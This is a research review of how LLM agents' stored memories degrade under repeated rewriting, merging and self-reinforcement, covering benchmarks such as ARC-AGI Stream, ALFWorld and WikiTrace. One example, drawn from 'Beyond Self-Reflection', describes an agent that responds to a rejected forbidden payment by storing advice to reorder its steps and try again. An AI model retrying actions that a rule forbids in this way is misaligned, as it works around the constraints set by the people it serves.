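*Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* (Dylan Zhang, 2026) describes how GPT-5-mini rewrote its lesson from one puzzle 50 times. The solver had to recolour the largest object in a grid. In the first version, the model advised computing a property of the objects, "e.g., max size". In the fiftieth, it advised finding "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute". The later advice is correct, but an agent reading it can't tell whether to compare the objects by size, height or number of corners.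 The model could see the puzzle at every rewrite, so it could have restored the word "size".

### Why details disappear

Zhang points out that a model updates a lesson by generating a new text rather than copying the old one, and the next update starts from that new text. Specific details are the most likely to drop out because they are the hardest to predict from the rest of the lesson. Over many rounds, the stored lessons drift towards what the model is most likely to write when producing a good lesson. This explanation fits the examples, although the researchers didn't measure how predictable the lost words were.

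Even a small risk per rewrite adds up. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping the word "size" and nothing restores it, the word has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of surviving 50 rewrites and less than a 2% chance of surviving 200.

A lesson can become more highly rated even as it loses useful detail. In ExpeL, where a model votes on rules, one rule for ALFWorld started as useful advice on examining one object with another, such as a mug with a lamp, and had 28 votes. After 200 updates it had 99 votes and opened with "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which any agent would try to do anyway. A rule keeps its votes when an edit changes its advice, so most of the 99 votes were for earlier versions.

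### Puzzles with the correct solutions supplied

Zhang's team built a test called ARC-AGI Stream to separate the damage done by rewriting from the damage done by bad evidence. It uses puzzles in the style of ARC, a reasoning test in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Each puzzle combines one of six ways of selecting objects (such as by colour, size or position inside a frame) with one of seven operations (such as recolouring or mirroring). The model has to write a Python program that applies the rule.

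In the main experiment, the model wrote its lessons from correct programs that the researchers supplied, so it could not have misdiagnosed a failure or graded its own answers too leniently.

Zhang took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and fed them, with their solutions, through the consolidation loop. When GPT-5.4 tried the same puzzles again with the resulting lessons, its accuracy was about 54%. (The project's summary says that it failed on 54%, but the chart shows an accuracy of 54%.)

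When the model read all 19 solutions at once and wrote its lessons in one pass, it still solved 18 of the puzzles, but when it updated its lessons step by step, it solved 10. In ten repeats of the comparison, the one-pass method averaged 70.0% and step-by-step updating averaged 55.8%. The 14-point gap is too large to be explained by chance, but it is a third of the gap in the first run.

The starting figure of 100% probably exaggerates the damage. In a wider test, the team used 33 puzzles that, by its account, GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of ten runs without memory, and the average was 58.5%. If the model could reliably solve 19 of these and solved the other 14 at least half the time, the average would be at least 79%. Some of the original 19 successes were therefore probably lucky, and the model would have failed those puzzles on a second attempt even without memory.

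The results on the 33 puzzles are better evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 55.1% after one round of updating its lessons from the correct solutions, and 38.5% after ten rounds. The puzzles and solutions were the same both times, and only the number of rounds differed. After the tenth round, the model failed 13 puzzles in all ten attempts.

### Pooling unlike tasks

Zhang describes three ways the lessons go wrong. In the first, the model merges records that don't belong together. One lesson from ARC-AGI Stream started with a correct rule for keeping only the objects inside a frame. The model then added that the solver should look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and mark the inner object with the outer object's colour. The shape comparison came from a second type of puzzle and the colour markers from a third. No puzzle combined all the steps, so the lesson was false, although each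 part came from a correct solution.

Merging can also leave the store with lessons for only one type of task. After ten rounds through 19 puzzles of all six types, GPT-5.4 had a single lesson left, about picking out a frame and hollowing the objects inside it. On a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour, it looked for a frame, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests. Without the lesson, the same model wrote a short program that passed all ten.

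GPT-5.4 could distinguish the types when it didn't have to merge them. When it was allowed to keep whole records, its store held examples of all six types, but only after 568 puzzles.

### Losing the conditions

A lesson can also lose the words that limit when it applies. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory with school science tasks, one stored lesson was that a lighter, fire source or oven "MAY BE NECESSARY" to change the state of a substance. This advice helps an agent boil water but would mislead one asked to freeze it. Tang and colleagues, who test lessons before storing them, give higher scores to lessons with stated conditions or exceptions than to broad rules of thumb.

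Zhang found that, across 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent using lessons from all the tasks so far finished 203 points behind one using lessons from only the current task. Part of that gap is not due to rewriting, because a store built for the current task contains little that could distract the agent.

A longer run in ALFWorld shows how lessons lose their conditions. GPT-5.4 first wrote ten general lessons from 768 successful attempts. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the store 200 times as it read more successful attempts. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons opened with the advice to always light the target with the desk lamp, which is relevant to only 8 of the 48 test tasks. Two lessons were identical, and the store no longer included the useful lesson that an agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it into the fridge or the sink. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B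 solved 41 of the 48 tasks with the original ten lessons, 22 with the final store, and 19 without memory.

A stronger model might have rewritten the store better, and repeated consolidation doesn't always cause damage. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows two ALFWorld memories through a series of updates. A rule about using the desk lamp gained support from new kinds of objects and stayed usable, while the details of an errand with a remote control faded. Consolidation should work this way, but the paper illustrates it with only one run.

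### Fitting only the cases already seen

A lesson can become too narrow as well as too general. Zhang gave a model puzzles of only one type, round after round. The model kept solving exact repeats, but its accuracy fell sharply on slightly different puzzles of the same type. The page illustrates this with the "largest object" lesson, a poor example because that lesson became too vague.

A better example comes from running ACE, a design that adds short entries to a list, on ALFWorld. One entry covered every task in which the agent heats an object and puts it somewhere, but its advice was to place the mug in the cabinet as soon as it was hot. Other tasks of this type involve different objects, and the destination may be a countertop or a shelf. The entry doesn't help an agent with a hot potato, and an agent that follows it too literally will look for the wrong place.

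### Which part of the update does the damage?

The researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update and measured its accuracy after 400 updates, each with one new puzzle.

| What the store contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model could add, edit and delete | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could only add | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add and delete | 64.0% |
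| Lessons that it could only add, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Records in plain language | 70.4% |
| Records with the correct code | 76.6% |

Accuracy rose by about 21 points when the model could add and delete lessons but not edit them. Deleting lessons was harmless or useful. Hiding the earlier lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised accuracy by 20 points, which suggests that a flawed lesson also distorts the ones written after it. The three results with restricted updates seem to come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

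Hiding the earlier lessons from the model isn't a practical remedy, because the model then can't avoid repeating them. With eight puzzles per update, the store grew to almost five times as many entries as when the model could see its earlier lessons, and eventually overflowed the context window.

The team concludes from the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, that the model loses information the first time it writes a lesson. But records in plain language scored only 70.4%, so the advantage of the other records may come from the code, which the model could adapt directly.

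The length of the text doesn't explain the damage. When the researchers padded the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than 4 points. Waiting for more evidence before each update helped. After 400 puzzles, accuracy was 59.0% with 32 puzzles per update, compared with 43.2% with one.

The researchers also used a program to search for better instructions for the model that read the damaged lessons. The best instructions it found were to treat any stored strategy as "a tentative hint" and to ignore it if the examples conflicted with it. They raised the model's accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%.

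### When models manage their own memory

The loop might force a model to rewrite lessons it would otherwise leave unchanged, so the team gave four models a coding agent called OpenCode, their maximum reasoning budget and freedom to inspect, revise and delete their notes. The team tested the models on 50 puzzles at several points during the process.

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
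|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below where they had started, but Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them.

Some of the decline comes from measuring it from the peak, since even a score that varied only at random would usually end below its highest value. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory, which is hardly a rise. The falls of 22 points for the two weakest models are harder to attribute to chance. The same caution applies to the team's tests of seven published memory designs. Each design fell from its peak on at least one benchmark, but a drop measured this way can never be negative, so random variation alone could produce some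 of these falls.

### Keeping the records and writing no lessons

If rewriting does the damage, an agent could keep its records and let the model use them directly. Zhang tested this on ARC-AGI Stream by letting the model keep or delete records but not write lessons. It did as well as, or better than, a model that could also write lessons. When the researchers took a store containing both records and lessons and showed the model only the lessons, its accuracy never rose above the no-memory baseline. When they showed it only the records, it kept nearly all of the benefit of the full store.

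In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini solved an average of 91% of the tasks over four runs when its context window held the records of all its past attempts. It solved 75% with ACE, 69% with Agent Workflow Memory, 57% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 52% without memory. On the shopping tasks of WebShop, however, GPT-5 mini scored 59 out of 100 with Agent Workflow Memory and 53 with all the records, though it scored 63 with a selection of 32 records.

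Before the ALFWorld test, GPT-5.4 had turned each attempt into a record containing a description, a tidied list of actions and some "strategic guidelines", which are effectively lessons. The result is therefore good evidence against merging lessons from different attempts, but weaker evidence against writing lessons at all.

Records also can't accumulate forever, because the context window is finite. Zhang recommends keeping a curated selection and accepts that agents working over long periods will need general lessons too. As a compromise, Zhang proposes letting the model decide when to consolidate, but results from the ten repeated runs were mixed. With one puzzle per update, a model that could choose reached 49.0%, compared with 43.2% for one that had to consolidate every time. With eight puzzles per update, it did worse, at 39.8% compared with 47.8%.

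### WikiTrace: a path back to the source

An agent can also keep both the lesson and its evidence. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why it might need to. According to an ExpeL rule for ALFWorld's lamp tasks, the task is complete when the lamp is on and the object is either beside it or in the agent's hand. The agent found a vase on the desk, switched on the lamp and declared the task done, but it failed because it had to be holding the vase.

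The model that wrote the rule had added the words about the surface in an edit, after reading a batch of successful attempts. In one of those attempts, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, but the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up. The agent with the vase couldn't see the record of this attempt, which contradicted the rule.

Lee and colleagues designed a memory system, WikiTrace, that stores three linked texts for each attempt:

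- The **raw record** contains every action and reply, along with the agent's reasoning at the time.
- The **compilation** is a model's account of why the attempt succeeded or failed.
- The **insights** are up to three lessons, each with a note on when it applies, the attempt it came from and whether that attempt succeeded.

The software never merges, edits or deletes a lesson. This leaves duplicates and contradictions in the store, and the agent has to sort them out when it works on a task.

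At the start of a task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past attempts. The instructions tell it to open the source of a lesson if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson, and to look again whenever an action fails. They also warn that the explanation of a failure is a guess and that "Only the raw turns are certain." The Smallville characters' reflections also had pointers to the supporting memories, but nothing prompted the characters to follow them before acting.

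### Gains and regressions

An average score can hide harm, because an agent may solve ten new tasks and fail ten that it used to solve. Lee and colleagues therefore report two rates. Let B be the majority result of three attempts at a task without memory, and M the result of an attempt with memory, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure:

$$\text{Gain} = P(M = 1 \mid B = 0), \qquad \text{Regression} = P(M = 0 \mid B = 1)$$

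They tested WikiTrace with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on five benchmarks, divided into eight sets of tasks. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting puzzles), AppWorld (simulated apps), and customer service for an online shop. To measure what the links add, they also ran a version with the same lessons but no access to the lessons' sources.

The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with WikiTrace's unmerged lessons alone and 90.2 with all of WikiTrace, so most of the improvement came from the lessons. The links added 3.2 points, and they added 1.8 with a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, on PlanCraft and ScienceWorld. ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank scored between 80.3 and 81.7, but the researchers had adapted them to learn from one pass over a fixed set of attempts, which removed ExpeL's retries.

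The regression rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it usually solved. A memory system with a regression rate of about 10% may therefore be doing no harm, and WikiTrace's lower rate means that it prevented some chance failures. WikiTrace also produced larger gains than the lessons alone. On PlanCraft, it solved 70% of the tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, compared with 58% for the lessons alone.

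The links may not explain the whole difference, because WikiTrace's instructions also encourage the agent to doubt its lessons. In the three simulated worlds, attempts in which the agent never opened a source still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the same attempts with the lessons alone. The agent also reported using fewer lessons in those attempts. Testing a version with the same warnings but no sources to open would show how much the caution contributes by itself. Caution did contribute by itself when the instructions for ARC-AGI Stream told the model to distrust its memory.

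Some direct evidence suggests that reading the sources helps. The agent opened them in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. A panel of language models read the agent's reasoning and judged that the source changed its plan in 43% of the attempts in which it opened one. When the source changed the plan, the agent did 8.3 points better than with the lessons alone, compared with 4.4 points better when the source only confirmed the plan or went unused. However, the agent chose when to look, so the two groups of attempts may differ in other ways.

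The links also made it safer to learn from failures. On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, lessons from failed attempts alone led to better scores than lessons from successful ones alone, but they also caused more regressions when the agent couldn't check them against their sources. Access to the sources cut the regression rate for these lessons from 9.3% to 7.1% on PlanCraft, but only from 9.4% to 8.9% on ScienceWorld.

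### The revised PlanCraft lesson, and what a link can't settle

PlanCraft lesson 83 came from a failed attempt and wrongly ruled out a crafting procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent that had only the lessons followed lesson 83 and failed. The WikiTrace agent noticed the conflict, opened the records, and saw in the log of a successful attempt that the procedure worked. It rejected lesson 83 and completed the task.

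The agent can't write to the store, so it corrected the lesson only in its own reasoning. Lesson 83 is still stored in its original wording, and the next agent has to discover the mistake again.

A link also doesn't verify a lesson, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It leads to one attempt, which may be consistent with a false lesson. For example, rereading the log behind "The reading lamp does not work" would only make the agent more confident in that lesson.

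WikiTrace also depends on a store small enough to read in full. In ALFWorld, 50 attempts produced 141 lessons, and all of them went into the agent's first message. At that rate, an agent that finished 50 tasks a week would accumulate more than 7,000 lessons in a year. The software would then have to choose which ones to show, and it might leave out a conflicting lesson that would have prompted the agent to check the records.

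## How a stored conclusion steers later behaviour

To find out whether a stored lesson causes an agent's behaviour, researchers have to change the lesson while keeping the model and the task the same.

### Erasing one belief at a time

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Its instructions encouraged curiosity but set no task. Every hour the software emptied the context window and reset the island but kept the agent's memory files, one for past events and one for knowledge and techniques. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there.

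The researchers then set four goals, with an hour for each, and compared these agents with 13 newcomers whose memory files were empty. The experienced agents usually did better. On average they got 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any newcomer's.

To find out what the notes contributed, the researchers chose three experienced agents and erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each agent's files. They ran the edited and original versions of each agent five times on each goal.

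| Erased from the files | Was it true? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: throwing the rock hard creates more cubes | Yes | It built two five-block towers instead of six |
| Agent 7: cubes must be thrown, not placed, to build a tower | No | It built taller towers |
| Agent 1: a cube thrown in mid-jump flies much higher | Yes | It took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire, but got more objects up there when that was the goal |

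Agent 2's result of two towers is what we would expect from an agent that doesn't know how to make more cubes, since twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change, so the editing hadn't simply confused it.

Agent 1's result shows that a true lesson can also do harm, because the throwing technique suited one goal but distracted the agent from another. Without it, the agent probably carried objects up and placed them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

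This is better evidence than the memory-wiping test on Reflexion's old logs, because the same model attempted each goal several times with and without the belief. Cloos and colleagues describe four significant differences in twelve comparisons, where chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. However, they chose the three agents because their notes were interesting, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a stored belief matters this much. They also erased the records of events along with the conclusions, so either could have influenced the agent's behaviour.

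*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes finer edits that would help with the second problem. The software can keep the heading that introduces a lesson and leave the space below it empty, fill that space with meaningless symbols, scramble the actions the lesson mentions, or insert an unrelated lesson. If the symbols work as well as the lesson, the agent isn't using the lesson's meaning.

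*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) ran a similar test on agents trained to keep notes in files. When the software first replaced an agent's context, the researchers split the run into copies that were identical except for the notes. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5. Both changes lowered it in all four environments tested. These notes carry an agent through a single long task, so the drop may come more from losing track of progress than from losing a lesson.

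Other methods give weaker evidence. *REM* (2026) checked whether the wording of a stored text reappeared in a coding agent's work, which doesn't prove that the text changed any decision. Switching the whole memory on and off shows that it has some effect, but not what the agent takes from it. In an example from *ReplayLens* (2026), an agent chooses option A after reading earlier scores. It may have compared the scores, but it may also prefer the name "A" or pick whatever comes first in the list. The researchers built five pairs of memory systems. The two systems in each pair led to the same choices as each other, both with memory on and with it off, but to different choices when the stored options, with their scores, were moved to new positions.

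### Copying earlier work

Agents that store whole attempts tend to repeat them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that save each task with its solution. One writes programs to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on household and industrial devices. Before each new task, the software retrieves one to four similar tasks as examples. The more closely the new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's solution resembled the old solution. The researchers call this *experience-following*.

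The correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct solutions. Xiong and colleagues therefore ran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its own solutions with correct ones. The agent did better immediately, and the gap widened over time if it had been storing all its work, or all the work that a language model approved. That is what we would expect if the agent copied a mistake, stored the copy, and later copied that too.

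The table shows how the three agents did under different rules for adding to the store. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini and started with the same examples. The strict check compared each solution with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Device attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
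| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Whatever a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Whatever passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference for device attacks was too small to mean much. The model's approval helped a great deal with hospital records but hurt the driving agent.

The researchers also tried deleting records according to how well they had served. Suppose the software has retrieved a record $f$ times, and $\Phi_m$ is the evaluator's score for the agent's work on the m-th of those occasions. The software deletes the record if

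$$f > n \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{f}\sum_{m=1}^{f}\Phi_m \le \beta$$

A record is deleted only if its average falls below β after at least n uses, so one or two unlucky tasks can't remove it. With the strict evaluator, this rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on device attacks. With the language model as evaluator, it lowered accuracy on device attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model's wrong verdicts removed useful examples.

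Deleting records that the software rarely retrieved was safer but added little. It shrank the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. Using both rules together left 248 records and an accuracy of 42.9%. (The published formula would delete only records that fail both tests, but a store that small implies that failing either was enough.)

Some of the deleted records may have contained correct solutions. They looked relevant, but the agent's new solutions didn't resemble them, so they gave it little guidance. In the version published in 2026, Xiong and colleagues conclude that results on later tasks can indicate the quality of old records without separate labelling. However, a record that the software retrieves mostly for hard tasks will get a low average even if it helps.

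These agents stored solutions, but a similar pattern holds for written lessons. In *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), an agent that stored only selected lessons did substantially better than one that stored all of them. Deleting the lessons that proved least useful improved its results further.

### Advice that agents store and don't follow

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, found that agents often don't act on good advice in their own notes. They compared people with four agent designs, including ReasoningBank, on three games in which the obvious move is often a bad one. In CircleCat, for example, the player places walls on a board to trap a cat before it reaches the edge. Beginners tend to put each wall next to the cat, although blocking a distant gap can close several escape routes at once.

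The people improved within a few games. All nine CircleCat players got better at lengthening the cat's escape route, and all 12 Four in a Row players chose moves closer to those of a program that plays perfectly. The agents played 128 games each, and their improvements were small and soon disappeared. Better moves didn't always lead to more wins, even for people. The median CircleCat player won 20% of games at both the start and the end.

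An agent design called CEL writes its own strategy guide. Before CEL's 50th game of CircleCat, the guide already advised closing gaps that several escape routes share. But in that game the agent let the cat come within one step of the edge before blocking an exit, and the cat escaped through another. The agent then added about 2,000 characters to the guide. In the next game the cat again got next to the edge, this time with two exits open. The agent blocked one, noted that the other was still open, and lost, then made the guide longer again.

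ReasoningBank had a similar problem in Othello, where a player with no legal move has to pass. In two consecutive games it stated that it needed to keep moves available, then ran out of them and lost heavily.

These agents may have lacked the skill to carry out their advice rather than ignored it. To close a shared gap, the agent has to work out every route the cat could take. In Four in a Row, CEL announced a winning move that didn't win because it had misjudged the board, and a longer guide doesn't fix that. Guo and colleagues chose these games to illustrate the failures and didn't run the agents without the advice, so we can't tell whether the agents would have played even worse without it.

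The difference between the cat and the island may be how much work the advice leaves to the agent. "Throw the rock hard to get more cubes" and agent 7's false belief that it should throw cubes instead of placing them each amount to a single command. Advice to avoid something is easier still to follow, because the agent only has to leave it alone.

### Avoidance that hides its own mistake

In the lamp example, the agent that stored "The reading lamp does not work" never found out that the power had returned. We can call this *self-sealing avoidance* because the lesson keeps the agent from collecting evidence against it. Du warns of it but doesn't measure how often it happens.

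A made-up case shows how long such a mistake might last. An agent has two tools, which succeed 85% and 60% of the time. After an unlucky failure with the first tool, it writes "The first tool fails" and switches to the second. If it still tries the first tool on a random 5% of runs, it will wait an average of 1/0.05 = 20 runs for new evidence. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it won't try the tool within those 20 runs.

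Each run with the worse tool adds 0.25 failures on average. The last column of the table shows the loss from retrying if the lesson is right and the first tool never works.

| Share of runs on which the agent retries the first tool | Average wait for new evidence | Extra failures before the first retry, if the lesson is false | Extra failures per 100 runs, if the lesson is true |
|---|---|---|---|
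| 20% | 5 runs | 1 | 12 |
| 5% | 20 runs | about 5 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 runs | about 25 | 0.6 |
| 0% | Forever | 25 per 100 runs, without end | 0 |

The first retry has a 15% chance of failing, which would seem to confirm the lesson. Even if it succeeds, the agent may not delete its note that the tool fails.

Nothing in the agent's log looks wrong in the meantime, because the second tool works more often than not. The deletion rule that Xiong and colleagues tested could also miss the problem. If the rule removes records only when their average success is below 50%, it keeps a lesson that leads to 60% success, even though the agent would succeed 85% of the time without that lesson. To notice the loss, someone has to compare the agent with a version that hasn't read the lesson.

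One remedy is to let such lessons expire, so that the agent has to test the tool again. Du lists expiry dates, confidence scores and checks for contradictions as necessary safeguards, but considers all of them underdeveloped.

An agent can correct a wrong conclusion by retesting it. One of the island agents had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. It later tried from a higher position, succeeded, and then used the rock as a step. Another agent never wrote down how to jump onto a raised platform, and it never got onto one in 30 hours or in the tests afterwards. The island agents had been told to explore and had nothing to lose by trying, unlike many agents that do real work.

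An agent can also keep using stored experience that no longer works. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents whose experience was out of date because an online service had changed. The service could accept an outdated request without reporting an error, and experienced agents tended not to check the result. Labelling each memory with the version of the service did little, because the agents didn't act on the label. Making them read back what they had written helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Having the service return the saved data with its reply took less computation and let many agents notice the mistake on their own.

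Agents don't always correct a lesson when they see clear evidence against it. In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), the rules forbid paying for a changed reservation with a travel certificate. An agent tries it, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. Following this advice gets the payment rejected again, so the lesson doesn't hide the evidence against it, but the agent can misread the next rejection in the same way. The paper's remedy is to have other models write the lesson and to store it only if every reviewer agrees.

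### Why a store can end up mostly true or mostly false

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent keeps adding its own answers to a store and never removes any. Some designs work this way, including ReasoningBank.

Each run used one made-up fact, such as a financial figure for an invented company. The store began with ten records, some giving the true figure and others a version with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, the model answered a question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store.

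Let f be the false share of a store with n records, and let γ be the probability that the agent's next answer is false. One more record changes the false share, on average, by

$$\Delta f = \frac{\gamma - f}{n+1}$$

The share of false records in the store tends to rise when the agent's new records are false more often than the existing ones. Suppose six of ten records are false and the next one has an 80% chance of being false. Adding it raises the expected share from 60% to 61.8%. If four of ten are false and the next one has a 20% chance of being false, the expected share falls from 40% to 38.2%. Small differences near an even split can grow, because the more false records the agent reads, the more likely it is to write another.

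Chen and colleagues ran this 220 times with five open-weight models, starting with nine false records out of ten. The store ended at least 51% false in 173 runs, no more than 31% false in 39, and in between in only eight. When they were simulated with random answers that ignored the store and were false 30% of the time, more than a third of runs ended between 35% and 50% false. The wrong share also settles at one level in the fixed-point model of lenient self-grading, but in the experiments with real models the same starting mix could lead to a mostly false store or a mostly true one.

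Two runs with Gemma 3 27B show how early runs can diverge. In both, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run it gave the true figure anyway, went on to do so in 148 of 150 steps, and finished with a store that was 7% false. In the other it gave the false figure, never gave the true one, and finished with a store that was 99.4% false, the highest share possible because the one true record could not be removed.

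The snowball is probably only part of the explanation. The two runs concerned different invented companies, and across the 220 runs, the choice of fact accounted for 58% of the variation in results and the choice of model for only 6%. A model may lean towards one of the two figures from the start and fill the store with it. Chen and colleagues also found that four of the five models drifted towards the truth on average at the starting mix, yet most of those models' runs still ended mostly false. They say they have no mechanism to explain this.

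They expected stronger models to do better and predicted that fewer than half of those models' runs would end mostly false. But 85% did (all 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 for GPT-4o). Both models were already dated by 2026, and newer ones might behave differently.

The models' answers were fairly reasonable, since most people would trust the figure in nine records over a different figure in one if the company was invented and they couldn't look it up. The fault lies in the design, which saves the agent's answer as if it were new evidence. After 100 steps the agent may see a hundred records that agree, all copied from the first nine. Gemma 3 27B's results are harder to excuse when it started with nine true records and one false one, because half of its 20 runs still ended mostly false.

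The models repeated wrong records less often when the facts were real than when they were invented. Chen and colleagues reran the experiment with 36 real places and their capitals. When all eight retrieved records named the wrong capital, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41% for those they had learned best. With invented facts, they repeated the error every time. An agent's lessons about a company's private software are probably closer to the invented facts, since the model can't have learned about that software in training.

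### Checking early, and letting in only what agrees

The researchers next replaced 15 of the 150 answers with the true figure, as if someone had checked the facts on those occasions. They varied only the timing of these checks.

| When the 15 checks took place | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| No checks | 47% |

Each row covers only 15 runs, so the exact percentages mean little. But the order was the same in a later experiment with 45 or more checks and 220 runs for each schedule.

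Early checks lower the share of false records more than late ones because the store is still small. Adding one true record to a store where nine of ten records are false lowers the false share from 90% to 82%. Adding the same record to a store where 135 of 150 are false lowers it only to 89.4%. Early checks also change what the agent reads for the rest of the run. A person who can review only some of an agent's lessons should therefore probably start with the first ones. If the reviewer can delete false lessons as well as add true ones, a late review will help more than it did here.

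Another idea is to admit a new record only if it agrees with what the store already contains. In all five models, this *consistency gate* helped or did no harm when nine of the ten starting records were true, but made things worse when nine were false. With only one true record in the store, at least seven of any eight records the software picks are false, so the gate rejects every correct answer. In a repeat with three models, the stores ended 73%, 75% and 93% false without the gate and 99.4% false with it. Commercial designs may use better gates that weigh other signs of quality besides agreement.

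Labelling each record with its source didn't reliably help either. With labels, one model's probability of giving the false figure fell from 80% to 22%, but another's rose from 31% to 58%. An agent's own records are sometimes at least as accurate as the ones it started with, so the label alone doesn't show which figure is true.

### When the search always finds the same records

Most of these results depend on the software picking records at random, which real agents rarely do. Chen and colleagues also tried a search that ranks records by how closely their embeddings match the question. With this search, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% when one of the ten starting records was false, but rose from 93% to 100% when nine were.

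The starting mix was decisive because the ranked search kept returning the same eight records. In one check, it returned an identical selection on 59 consecutive steps. The agent continued to add answers to the store but never read them. A keyword search had the same effect because every record about the company matched the question equally well, and the software returned the oldest ones.

This test used only two models, and its false figure differed from the true one by a single digit, so no search based on the question could tell the two figures apart. Real lessons differ more in their wording, and a new one might rank higher than the old. But an operator who adds a correction to an agent's store can't be sure that the agent will read it. If the search still ranks the old lesson higher, the correction will have no effect until someone deletes that lesson.
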